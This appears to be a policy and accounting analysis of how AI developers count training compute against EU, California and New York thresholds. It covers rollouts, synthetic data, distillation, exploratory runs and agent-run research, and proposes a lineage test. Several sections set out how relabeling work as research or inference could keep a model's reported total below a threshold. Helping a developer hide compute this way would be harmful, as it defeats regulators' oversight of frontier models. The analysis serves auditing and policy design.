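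Under US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), companies record most research and development as an expense in the period it happens. The rule, Topic 730, defines development as turning knowledge into a plan or design for a new product or a significant improvement to an existing one, and excludes routine changes to existing products. Separate rules for software let companies record some development costs as an asset and charge them to later years. Cost of revenue is what a company spends to deliver the products it sells, such as the computing that answers paying customers. GAAP gives little guidance on where that category ends.

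International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which most countries outside the US use for listed companies, separate research from development more sharply. Under the standard IAS 38, companies expense research immediately but must record development as an asset once they can demonstrate six things, including that the product is technically feasible, that they intend to finish it and that it will probably bring in money. Two companies could thus train identical models using the same number of FLOP, and one could record the cost as this year's expense while the other spread it over several years.

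OpenAI's audited accounts show how one supplier's bills can end up in several categories. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, breaks down the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. About $10.59 billion was research and development, $6.05 billion was cost of revenue and $527 million was sales and marketing. Some of this may not be for chips, since OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue.

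No one could calculate a training total from the $10.59 billion, because it would include experiments, failed runs and any work on models that OpenAI never released, and it covers a calendar year instead of the life of one model. OpenAI's total research and development expense, which includes researchers' pay, was $19.18 billion that year, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, puts its compute and infrastructure expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

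Companies can also book inference compute in more than one way. Epoch AI put inference compute at $4 billion in its estimate of what it cost OpenAI to run GPT-5, counting free and paying users together. A company might instead treat free use as a way to find customers and book it under sales and marketing. That choice changes the reported cost of revenue without affecting any model's training compute.

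### Gross margin and tax credits

Companies have financial reasons to prefer some labels. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, and investors use it to judge whether a product could eventually pay for itself. *Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis by the investment site Augment, calls it the number that most separates optimists from pessimists about AI companies.

Suppose the invented developer pays $2 per chip-hour, so its rollouts cost $80 million. Its revenue for the 90 days is $2 billion, and its cost of revenue without the rollouts is $800 million, for a gross margin of 60%. If its accountants book the rollouts as cost of revenue, the margin falls to 56%. Operating profit doesn't change, because the $80 million is an expense either way. A company that wants to look efficient will therefore prefer to call rollouts research and development.

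The financial incentive discourages a developer from falsely labeling rollouts as inference to stay under a compute threshold. That label would help when the developer counts FLOP, but it would lower the margin the developer reports. The developer can avoid this conflict by falsely calling them research in both places, which keeps the margin high and may keep the rollouts out of the training total.

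Tax relief can make the "research" label more attractive. The US research credit covers payments to use another company's computers for qualified research, but not depreciation on the taxpayer's own machines. Under one method, the credit is 14% of the year's qualified spending above half the average for the previous three years. If the $80 million qualifies, it could add up to $11.2 million to that year's credit, but it would raise the average and so reduce later credits. The UK has also let companies claim relief for cloud computing used in research since April 2023.

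Tax rules have sometimes discouraged companies from labeling costs as research. From 2022 to 2024, US companies had to spread their deductions for domestic research over five years, so calling a cost research delayed part of the tax saving. Since 2025 they have been able to deduct domestic research immediately, but they must still spread deductions for foreign research over 15 years. A developer with data centers in several countries could therefore have a tax reason to label identical jobs differently depending on where they run.

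Auditors and tax authorities check some of these labels, whereas California has nobody who routinely checks a training total.

### From the records to a regulatory figure

Finally, staff have to decide which chip-hours belong to a model and convert them into FLOP. If the invented developer's staff apply the pretraining utilization of 35% to all 120 million chip-hours, they get 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 41% too high. They need a separate utilization figure for each kind of work. Slurm can record GPU activity, but its summary reports show it as zero, so the staff would have to get the figures from individual job records.

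The quickest way to choose which chip-hours to count is to add up the accounts with "training" in their names. That gives the right answer only if every engineer picked the right account and the query includes every relevant account. A slower way is to start from the finished model and trace which jobs produced its weights and data. The EU's general rule is closer to this second method.

Relabeling at this last stage does not change the earlier records. The engineer may have charged the right account, Slurm may have stored the right hours and the accountants may have booked the right expense, but the total will still be too low if the person who writes the query leaves out the rollouts. An auditor would need to examine the query as well as the scheduler's log, because the log alone would show nothing wrong.

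Different labels for the same computing time can also all be correct. An engineer could call 40 million chip-hours "inference" because the model was only producing text, while an accountant could call them "research and development" because the company was building a product. Neither label shows whether the rollouts belong in the training total.

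## Training work booked as research or evaluation

"Research" is a broad label. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. The research and development category includes final training runs as well as experiments that led nowhere. An engineer can therefore truthfully label a job "research" even if it later helps build a released model. The label matters less than where the job's output goes, which the engineer may not know for months.

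### Exploratory runs, restarts and branches

Suppose a team trains a model to test a new mix of training text. The run produces test results and a checkpoint. If the team deletes the checkpoint, the run was research. But if the model turns out well, the team may continue from the checkpoint to avoid paying for the same training twice, and the experiment becomes the first part of a product's pretraining. The "research" label is then wrong, and neither Slurm nor Kubernetes updates it automatically.

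Restarts are simpler if the team keeps nothing. Hugging Face released SmolLM3, a small open model, in July 2025. It had restarted the model's pretraining after about a trillion tokens because of a bug in how its code set the starting weights on different chips. The successful run took about 11 trillion tokens, so the discarded attempt was about 8% of the combined total. Nothing from that attempt went into the released weights, so the EU's guidelines would exempt it.

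An abandoned branch is harder to classify. The team goes back to a saved checkpoint, tries a change for a few weeks and drops it. The branch contributes nothing to the final weights unless the team later trains on text the branch generated or merges its weights into the final model. The team can also reverse its decision to abandon the branch, so a developer that excludes the branch's compute has to check again that the branch went unused before filing a total.

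### Several candidates, or an average of them

A team may fine-tune five copies of a model with different data or random seeds, test them all and release the best. The developer can argue that only the released copy's fine-tuning was training and that the other four runs were experiments. The EU's guidelines support both counting and excluding those four runs, since they count the compute used to generate discarded text samples but exempt runs that only gave the staff information.

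The losing runs improve the product on average because they give the developer more candidates to choose from. If the candidates' scores vary randomly along a normal curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, a gain the developer couldn't expect from training only one.

Developers can also merge candidates by averaging their weights:

**W = (W₁ + W₂ + ... + Wₙ) / n**

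AllenAI described OLMo 2, an open model, in a January 2025 report. In the last stage of pretraining, it trained the 7-billion-parameter version three times on the same 50 billion tokens, in a different order each time, and averaged the resulting weights. All three runs contributed to the final model, so that stage used 150 billion training tokens rather than 50 billion. Leaving out two of the runs would lower the pretraining total by only about 2%, because the earlier stage used about 4 trillion tokens.

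Merging three models of that size by averaging them takes about 20 billion operations, which a modern accelerator finishes in far less than a second. Someone who counted only the job that wrote the final file would record almost no compute.

### Large teachers and small students

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token. Epoch AI divides the compute into training the teacher, producing its logits and training the student, and notes that policies typically count only the last of these. Its early example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Meta distilled the small and medium Llama 4 models from a larger model called Behemoth.

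Generating the teacher's logits can take more compute than training the student. Suppose a teacher has 300 billion active parameters and its student has 20 billion. For each token, the teacher's forward pass takes 2 × 300 billion operations, or 600 billion, while training the student takes 6 × 20 billion, or 120 billion. If the developer books the teacher's passes as research, it reports only a sixth of the compute for this stage, not counting the compute used to make the teacher.

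The EU's rule on private synthetic data probably covers logits, though a developer could argue that it doesn't because they aren't text. The student's weights change in response to each set of logits, and the guidelines' general rule covers compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Some developers train the teacher and student together (codistillation), as Epoch AI notes Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick. One forward pass can then help train the teacher and also supply the student's targets. "Teacher pretraining" would be an accurate label for that job, but it would hide the job's contribution to the student.

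### Evaluations that feed back into the model

Dean and Larsen want detailed records, but even they classify evaluation inconsistently. Their sample log lists an evaluation script under R&D, while their definition of internal inference includes evaluations.

An evaluation stops being purely diagnostic when its scores determine which checkpoint the developer releases. Such an evaluation usually takes little compute, though. If a model with 100 billion active parameters answers 10,000 questions at 5,000 tokens each, it performs about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold. Even a hundred such tests would not change a total that developers report to two significant figures.

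Evaluation matters more when the developer saves the answers and trains on them. According to its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek had a partly trained checkpoint answer questions, kept the correct answers and fine-tuned its base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek presented this as collecting data, and nothing suggests that it booked the work as evaluation. But an evaluation also involves answering questions and marking the answers, so an engineer who looked only at that step could reasonably label it data collection or evaluation.

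### The lineage test

A model's lineage is the record of the jobs, data and checkpoints that fed into its final weights. It suggests a test that doesn't depend on labels: **a job counts toward a model if its output changed the released weights or helped select them.**

A job can change the weights by producing a checkpoint that the developer trains further or merges, or by producing text, logits or scores that a later training job uses. A job helps select the weights if its result could have led the developer to release different ones. The test is close to the narrow version of Aguirre's causal graph, and both exclude experiments that only taught people something.

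A reused exploratory run is a clear case. In this invented example, the company calls the first job "research" and continues from its checkpoint:

| Job | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Company's label | Counts under the lineage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a new data mix | 4.0 | Research | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | 5.5 | Training | Yes |
| Post-training | 1.0 | Training | Yes |
| **Total by label** | **6.5** | | |
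| **Total by lineage** | | | **10.5** |

The model is below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York if compute is counted by job label, but above it if every job the weights passed through is counted. The company has no good argument for the lower figure, because the same weights passed through all three jobs and the first two are one pretraining run under two names. The first job therefore counts under the EU's rule on existing weights. It also counts under the state laws, because an "original training run" can't sensibly start halfway through.

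Suppose another company pretrains a model with 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, uses reinforcement learning to make five candidates from it at 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP each, and releases the best one. The total is 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP if only the released candidate counts and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if all five do.

The company can point out that the winner's weights would be identical without the other four runs, so those runs added nothing to the released model. A regulator can reply that the company didn't know which candidate would win and trained five to get a better one. The regulator has the better argument if the company planned to choose from a batch, since a different result in any of the five runs could have changed what it released. But a candidate that the company dropped early because of a software bug was never a real option for release. Neither state law settles this, so a company that counts only the winner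 and explains why has not clearly broken a rule.

Dean and Larsen's proposed log would supply some of the records the test needs. It has a field for whether an inference job's output feeds into training. Research jobs have no such field, only links to the jobs and agents they started and to any agent that started them. The log would therefore flag saved evaluation answers if the company filed the evaluation as inference, but those fields would not flag a research checkpoint that a team later continued by hand.

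### AI agents that do the research

Developers increasingly use AI agents to write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from below 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into categories. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work was fully autonomous.

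The estimate is only a rough guide because Claude was rating Claude's work. It is also a share of work rather than of compute, so readers can't work out from it how many FLOP the agents used or which model they were working on.

An agent uses compute for its own inference and for the jobs it launches. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats these as different inputs to progress. Agents, like human researchers, supply labor, while the experiments they run use R&D compute. In one of the paper's formulas, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labor alone speeds progress by about 46% and doubling compute alone by about 37%.

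The lineage test should apply to jobs an agent launches just as it does to jobs a person launches. If an agent starts a pretraining run whose weights go into the product, the run counts as training.

The agent's own inference is harder to classify. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that nine Claude agents ran from start to finish, using about $18,000 of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy 9,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilization, this would be about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of the American threshold.

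A whole company's agents use far more. According to IT之家, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. Suppose each decision took 2,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters (both numbers are invented). The month's total would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.4% of 10^26, spread over every project in the company. Agents that process long files at every step would use more. Even so, agent inference at this scale would rarely push a model over a threshold, although the experiments the agents launch easily could.

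The argument for counting the inference anyway is that agents are taking over work the EU's research exemption assumes people do. The Next Web reports that in one internal experiment, Claude matched human researchers' judgment about what to do next at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As agents make more of these decisions, less research will fit the exemption.

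Agents also seem to be speeding up improvements to the models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI. After allowing for the growth in compute for experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share at under half, rather than the 80% he takes from METR's report. Outsiders can't easily settle this because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

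Counting the compute that agents use to write training code could give equally capable models different totals. If two companies trained identical models with identical code, one written by engineers and the other by agents, only the second model's total would include the compute used to write the code. The code might also be used for later models, which would again raise the problem of dividing compute among them.

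On balance, an agent's reasoning and code should stay out of a model's total, while any text, scores or logits it produces for training should count, along with any tests it runs to choose the released weights. This leaves a gap, because an agent could run thousands of experiments to find the best settings for a final run, and none would count under the lineage test if only the settings carried over. The EU might still count them. Regulators could ask developers to report such searches separately, which would show their size without adding them to one model's total.

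Dean and Larsen would go further and count inference that supports experiments, data generation or training as capabilities compute. This rule suits a limit on a company's research as a whole, because nobody has to decide which model an agent was helping.

### Would this punish research?

A developer could object that counting exploration penalizes the companies that experiment most. A careful team that tried ten ideas would report more compute than a lucky team that tried one, even if both released the same model. The total would also be less informative about any particular model, because one experiment can inform several products.

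The objection is strong against a rule that counts everything, but the lineage test leaves out most exploration. Nine failed ideas add nothing to the total if the team deletes the checkpoints and keeps only what it learned. If a checkpoint went into three products, its compute should count in full toward each, because a threshold concerns what went into a model rather than how much the company spent. The three totals would overlap, but this is a problem only if someone adds them together. When Denain and Wu estimated companies' spending, they rightly counted a shared base model only once.

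*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead of individual models. That would reduce disputes over which of several near-identical models an experiment belongs to, though regulators would still have to decide which models belong to a family.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) says that in borderline cases it is better to count work that doesn't advance AI than to miss work that does. It too concerns limits on a company's research, where counting too much only makes the limit stricter. When a threshold applies to individual models, the burden of counting too much depends on the law. A California developer that already has one model above 10^26 must have a safety framework anyway, so a second covered model adds less work.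 In the EU, each model above 10^25 needs its own notification and evaluation.

The test could discourage useful research by counting losing candidates. A company close to a threshold might train one candidate instead of five and release a worse model, or a less safe one if it had planned to choose partly on safety. Regulators could reduce that pressure by exempting candidates that differ only in their safety training, but developers would then have a reason to describe other differences as safety training.

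## Reinforcement learning and data generation booked as inference

An engineer can accurately label rollouts as inference, but the rules in the EU, California and New York count them toward training compute. Rollouts occupy most of the chips used for reinforcement learning, so a developer that adds up only the jobs labeled "training" can miss a lot of compute.

### The reinforcement learning loop

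The AI company Reflection describes the whole loop in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights) that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token.

The loop begins with a task, such as fixing a bug. Inference servers run the current version of the model, which works on the task over many turns and executes commands in a sandbox, a disposable computing environment. Automated checks then score the result. On some tasks, a judge, a second model whose weights stay fixed, reviews the solutions that passed and can reject them. A separate group of chips, the trainer, uses batches of scored attempts to update the model's weights. The inference servers copy the new weights from the trainer's memory, verify them and continue generating.

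These steps overlap so that the trainer doesn't sit idle while the servers generate. The weights change several times during some long rollouts, so Reflection records which version produced each token. It uses the record to diagnose problems in training, but an auditor could use it too.

Generating and updating usually run on different software. *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits rollouts, as it does most systems that serve customers, so developers use the same kind of program for both. The trainer needs a different program because it processes finished text and must store intermediate results for the backward pass. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) split 80 GPUs between the two, running inference code on 64 and training code on 16.

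The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer paired with a pool of servers running SGLang, an open-source inference program. Reflection also used SGLang, both to generate Beam's rollouts and to measure how fast Beam could serve users. So the program name in a job log doesn't show which kind of work a chip was doing.

### Rollouts on separate and borrowed hardware

*LlamaRL* (2025) and *RolloutPipe* (2026) also describe using separate groups of chips to generate rollouts and update the model. A developer that separates the two can generate rollouts almost anywhere, because the rollouts don't depend on each other and the servers don't need fast links between them.

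Rollouts can run on spare capacity, which cloud providers sell at a discount on condition that they can take it back at short notice. *Spotlight* (2026) puts the discount at 71.5% and explains that these chips suit rollouts but not the tightly linked work of updating weights. *RLBoost* (2025) presents a system that runs training on reserved chips and sends some of the rollouts to spare ones. A company that does this buys compute for one training run in two ways, and could easily tag only the reserved chips as training.

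Machines outside the company can also generate the rollouts. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters using rollouts from volunteers' machines around the world, while a central cluster updated the weights. A total based on the central cluster's chip-hours would omit all the compute used to generate those rollouts.

*RLPE* (2026), an experiment in teaching a model to write prompts, rented five GPUs from the cloud company Fireworks AI. Two ran the trainer, one served the model for rollouts, and two served another model that graded the rollouts. If the bill separated training from serving, three of the five GPUs would appear under serving.

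Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, went further in *ROSE* and ran rollouts on GPUs that were serving customers. Companies buy enough of these GPUs for peak demand, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. When the researchers replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs, average compute utilization was 18.9%. Their system keeps the customers' model and the model in training on the same GPU, gives customers priority and uses the remaining capacity for rollouts. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as with a fixed set of GPUs, and the customers' requests still met their time limits.

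According to Gao and colleagues, different teams in the same company usually run the training and serving clusters. If the company charges each chip to the team that owns it, rollouts on serving chips will be recorded as customer inference even if nobody relabels them. The hours are also hard to divide because both models occupy the chip at once. Gao and colleagues tested models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which shows that the arrangement works but doesn't establish that leading developers use it.

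Some developers use the same chips to generate rollouts and update the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that alternates between these tasks. A single reservation can then cover both, and the developer would have to split the reservation's hours to book the rollouts in another category.

### Counting the operations

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. For a model with P active parameters that processes G tokens while generating, of which the trainer uses a fraction f:

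**Rollouts ≈ 2 × P × G**

**Updates ≈ 6 × P × f × G**

**Rollouts' share of FLOP = 2 / (2 + 6f)**

The table applies this to a model with 10^11 active parameters and 10^13 tokens. The last column assumes 5% utilization for rollouts and 30% for updates.

| Tokens the trainer uses | Rollouts (FLOP) | Updates (FLOP) | Rollouts' share of FLOP | Rollouts' share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 25% | 67% |
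| Half | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 40% | 80% |
| A quarter | 2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 57% | 89% |

Chip-hours are proportional to each FLOP figure divided by its utilization. In the first row, that gives 2 / 0.05 = 40 for rollouts and 6 / 0.30 = 20 for updates, so rollouts take two thirds of the hours. On H100s, that is about 11 million chip-hours for rollouts and 5.6 million for updates.

The utilization figures are plausible but uncertain. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

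Trainers often use only some of the tokens because many training methods compare several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the group provides almost no training signal. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded such groups and kept generating until they had a full batch of useful ones. The report on their successor model, *INTELLECT-3* (2025), also describes filtering during training. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the number of rollouts in a single step reached 5.7 times the batch size. If the trainer used only one batch's worth, rollouts accounted for about 66% of that step's FLOP.

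Research papers differ on whether their compute figures include rollouts. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares methods by the FLOP in each trainer's log, which covers updates but not generation. The utilization figure in *ThunderSync* (2026) also leaves out the FLOP and the GPUs used for rollouts. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts both generation and training. Any of these can be a sensible way to compare methods. But even if nobody falsified anything, a compliance officer who copied the total from a trainer's log would omit between 25% and 57% of the reinforcement learning FLOP in the table.

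### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more work per token as the text gets longer. *RSIMed* (2026), on training medical models, estimates that attention accounts for under 2% of the work in a forward pass at its own rollout lengths, 10% at 33,000 tokens and 29% at 124,000. Agents that work on a task for hours produce these longer texts.

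G has to include both the text the model reads and the text it writes. In Gao and colleagues' tests, input such as earlier turns and the results of commands made up 77% of tokens for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. Servers save work by keeping intermediate results for text they have already processed, but a weight update makes those results outdated. After an update, Beam's servers reprocess the whole conversation at the next turn. They reused saved results for more than 94% of input but still processed more new input than output for much of the run.

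Other models add to the total. In *RSIMed*, one copy of the model writes tasks, another solves them and a third judges the answers. Writing and judging took about a quarter of the estimated compute. The researchers had to assume how many tokens these two steps used, because the separate inference server didn't log them. A developer with the same setup could not report an exact total. Some trainers also run a frozen reference model, though in *CaPtain* (2026), a robot-control project, this took only 3% of the trainer's time.

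Tools matter less because sandboxes mostly run on ordinary processors. The American thresholds count integer operations too, but these processors add few of them. 100,000 processor cores each performing 10^10 operations a second for four weeks would add 2.4 × 10^21 operations.

### Measured shares

Most published measurements are of time or hardware rather than FLOP. *DORA* (2026) and *History Rhymes* (2025), two papers on faster reinforcement learning systems, report the share of running time spent on rollouts. The table lists them with the systems above.

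| Source | Measure | Rollouts' share |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | GPUs | 80% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | GPUs | 80% to 84% |
| Gao and colleagues | Time | Over 70% |
| *DORA* | Time per step | 50% to 80% |
| *RLBoost* | Time, on shared chips | Up to 90% |
| *History Rhymes*, up to 16,000 tokens | Time | 84% to 91% |
| *History Rhymes*, 32,000 tokens or more | Time | Over 95% |
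| *SortedRL*, up to 16,000 tokens | Computing resources | Up to 70% |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | FLOP | About 82% |

The papers that measure time mostly present ways to speed up rollouts, which gave the researchers a reason to choose settings where rollouts are slow. The GPU figures don't have this problem, because Reflection and Khatri's team were dividing up chips for their own runs, and they still gave about four fifths to generation. Together, the figures make it likely that rollouts take most of the chip-hours in reinforcement learning.

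They are a much weaker guide to FLOP, because a chip that waits an hour for the slowest rollout to finish adds a chip-hour but no arithmetic. Only *INTELLECT-2* gives a FLOP figure, and its wording is confusing. It reports a ratio "of training to inference FLOPs" of 4.5, but adds that the inference workers used significantly more compute than the trainer. If inference used 4.5 times as much as training, the formula implies that the trainer used only about 7% of the tokens. That would be a lot of waste even with heavy filtering, so the paper may count FLOP differently.

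### Reinforcement learning beside pretraining

Reinforcement learning added little to the compute used to train early reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues put it at 100,000 chip-hours for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the chip-hours used in pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated that it took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Both figures can be right only if the chips ran at more than five times their pretraining utilization, but utilization is normally lower in reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI's estimate was probably too high.

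The share has since grown quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for a fixed amount of total compute, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not hold for large ones.

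Beam's reinforcement learning used up to 2.2 times as many chip-hours as its pretraining. Pretraining took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning took about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks, or up to 7.1 million chip-hours.

The comparison in FLOP depends on a number that the chip counts don't supply. By the usual formula, pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The trainer had up to 1,920 GPUs. Suppose that they ran for all four weeks at 7.7% utilization, the figure Reflection measured when it trained Beam on very long texts. They would have added 0.8 × 10^24. The remaining 8,576 GPUs generated rollouts, and at their peak rate of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second they could have performed 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in that time:

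| Utilization during rollouts | Rollouts (10^24 FLOP) | Total with rollouts | Total without rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.8 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 9.3 | 13.5 | 4.1 |

The total passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 if utilization was above about 12%, which is within Denain and Wu's wider range. Without the rollouts, the total is less than half the threshold in every row. These are rough estimates, since the GPU counts are maximums and the table omits midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Reflection published the details itself, and nothing suggests it has mislabeled anything. For a model like Beam, which is far below the American threshold, booking rollouts as inference could still determine whether the EU's extra duties apply.

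### What sets rollouts apart from customer service

A customer's request comes from outside the company, usually through a paying account, whereas a rollout starts when a program takes a problem from a list. Khatri and colleagues' system drew 48 problems at a time and had the model attempt each one 16 times, a pattern that customers' requests don't follow. Lack of payment alone is weak evidence that a request was a rollout, because companies also serve free users and their own staff.

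The weights also change far more often than those of a model that serves customers, which typically stay the same for weeks or months. In Khatri and colleagues' largest run, the trainer made 7,400 updates, and in their setup it sends the servers new weights after each one. *INTELLECT-2* reports that sending 62 gigabytes of weights to the volunteers' machines took 14 minutes on average. This sign doesn't work for judges, because their weights never change during the run, so a server running a judge looks much like one running a product.

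The best evidence of whether a job was for training is where its output went. An answer to a customer leaves the company, while a rollout goes to the trainer with its score. The trainer may also need details that no customer would, such as the probability the model gave to each token. If the developer keeps the rollout files, they show that the output went into training, whatever label the job had. If it deletes them after each batch, an auditor would have to rely on network records or the trainer's log of what it read.

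Rollouts can also wait for seconds when the chips are busy, while customer requests have latency limits measured in milliseconds, according to Gao and colleagues. A developer could hide this difference by giving rollouts the same priority as customer requests, but it would then need more chips to keep its product fast.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data generation lacks some of these signs. The model that generates the data normally keeps the same weights throughout. It may be a different model from the one trained on the data, and that training may happen months later. From the outside, the work can look like a large inference job for an ordinary customer.

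The compute can be substantial because the writer is often larger than the learner. Relative to pretraining, it is:

**(2 × P_writer × D_written) / (6 × P_learner × D_total)**

Here D_written is the number of tokens the writer produces, and D_total is the number the learner trains on. If the writer has three times as many active parameters as the learner and supplies a quarter of the learner's tokens, writing takes 25% as much compute as pretraining. If the developer keeps only one sample in four, the figure rises to 100%.

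Epoch AI estimates about 25% for phi-4, a model whose developers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of its training text, and calls it a relatively extreme case. Generated data can also include whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as it did for Kimi K2. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so a developer that wrongly omitted it might still report a total close to the best-known outside estimate.

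The same infrastructure often supports several kinds of work. Reflection's sandboxes serve reinforcement learning, evaluations and synthetic data generation through one interface. Reflection also sampled text from two specialist versions of Beam and added it to the final model's fine-tuning data. Whether such text counts as rollouts or synthetic data makes little difference to the calculation, but a developer that records them separately needs to include at least one of the two categories in the total.

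### Customer conversations reused for training

Sometimes a company serves customers first and decides later to train on the conversations. If it trains on its model's answers, the job that generated them would count under the simplest form of the lineage test. There is no generation to count if the company uses only what the customers wrote.

Counting the compute used to generate the answers the company trains on would rarely matter. Suppose it trains on a billion answers of 2,000 tokens each, generated by a model with 10^11 active parameters. Generating them would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the EU threshold and 0.4% of the American one.

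Suppose the company picked its billion answers from a month's traffic of 10^15 tokens, and the EU's rule on discarded samples required it to count the answers it rejected. Generating all that traffic took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so any model trained on the selected answers, however small, would pass every threshold. This would be absurd, because the company would have run the same computation even if it had never trained on any of the answers.

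A better rule would exclude answers to requests that outside customers made for their own purposes, and count answers that the developer requested itself. This rule depends on purpose, which developers can misdescribe, but an outside customer leaves evidence such as an account, a payment or a network address. If a developer's own program sends a million prompts through the public product and saves the replies for training, it is generating data, even if the billing system records them as customer requests.

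The customer can also be a competitor. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Anthropic could correctly book that compute as customer inference, because it was answering outside requests. MiniMax's scheduler would have no record of it. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and 10^11 active parameters (both invented), generating the replies would have taken about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is too little to affect any threshold, although the text may have been much more useful to MiniMax than one would guess from the compute used.

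## How companies have shifted costs between categories in financial reports

Deliberate relabeling is better documented for money than for compute, and accounting researchers have tried to measure it. In classification shifting, a company moves an expense from one line of its income statement to another, which improves a subtotal that investors watch without changing the final profit.

### A four-line example

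Core expenses are the routine costs of making and selling products and running the company. Special items are unusual or infrequent costs, such as the cost of closing a factory. Analysts usually leave special items out of their forecasts because they don't expect them to recur.

Suppose a company has $1 billion in sales and closes a factory. It then adds $20 million of ordinary marketing costs to the bill for the closure. Ignoring tax and interest, its accounts change like this:

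| $ million | Correct labels | After shifting |
|---|---|---|
| Core expenses | 850 | 830 |
| Core earnings | 150 | 170 |
| Special items | 50 | 70 |
| Net profit | 100 | 100 |

If analysts had forecast core earnings of $165 million, the company would miss the forecast with the correct labels and beat it after shifting.

The food company Borden did this on a larger scale. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Borden had included $192 million of marketing expenses in a restructuring charge, according to *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006).

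Shifting an expense to another line has fewer drawbacks for a company than other ways of making its accounts look better. Booking next year's revenue early leaves less to report next year, whereas shifting an expense doesn't reduce later earnings. McVay also gives reasons why auditors may miss it. The paperwork for an expense can be too vague to show which line it belongs on, and auditors may check less carefully when net profit is unaffected. Companies with large special items also tend to be doing badly, so even their inflated core earnings look low.

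### McVay's test

An outsider can't see which expenses a company has moved, so McVay predicted each company's core earnings and looked for a pattern in the errors. Her sample had 76,901 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1989 to 2002, and 31% of them included special items that reduced profit. She measured core earnings as a share of sales, before depreciation, and used this model:

**Expected core earnings = b₀ + b₁ × last year's core earnings + b₂ × asset turnover + b₃ × last year's accruals + b₄ × this year's accruals + b₅ × sales growth + b₆ × any fall in sales**

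Asset turnover is sales divided by the assets used to produce them. Accruals are the part of profit that didn't arrive or leave as cash that year. McVay estimated the model separately for each industry and year, leaving out the company whose earnings she was predicting. The model typically explained 78% of the variation in core earnings.

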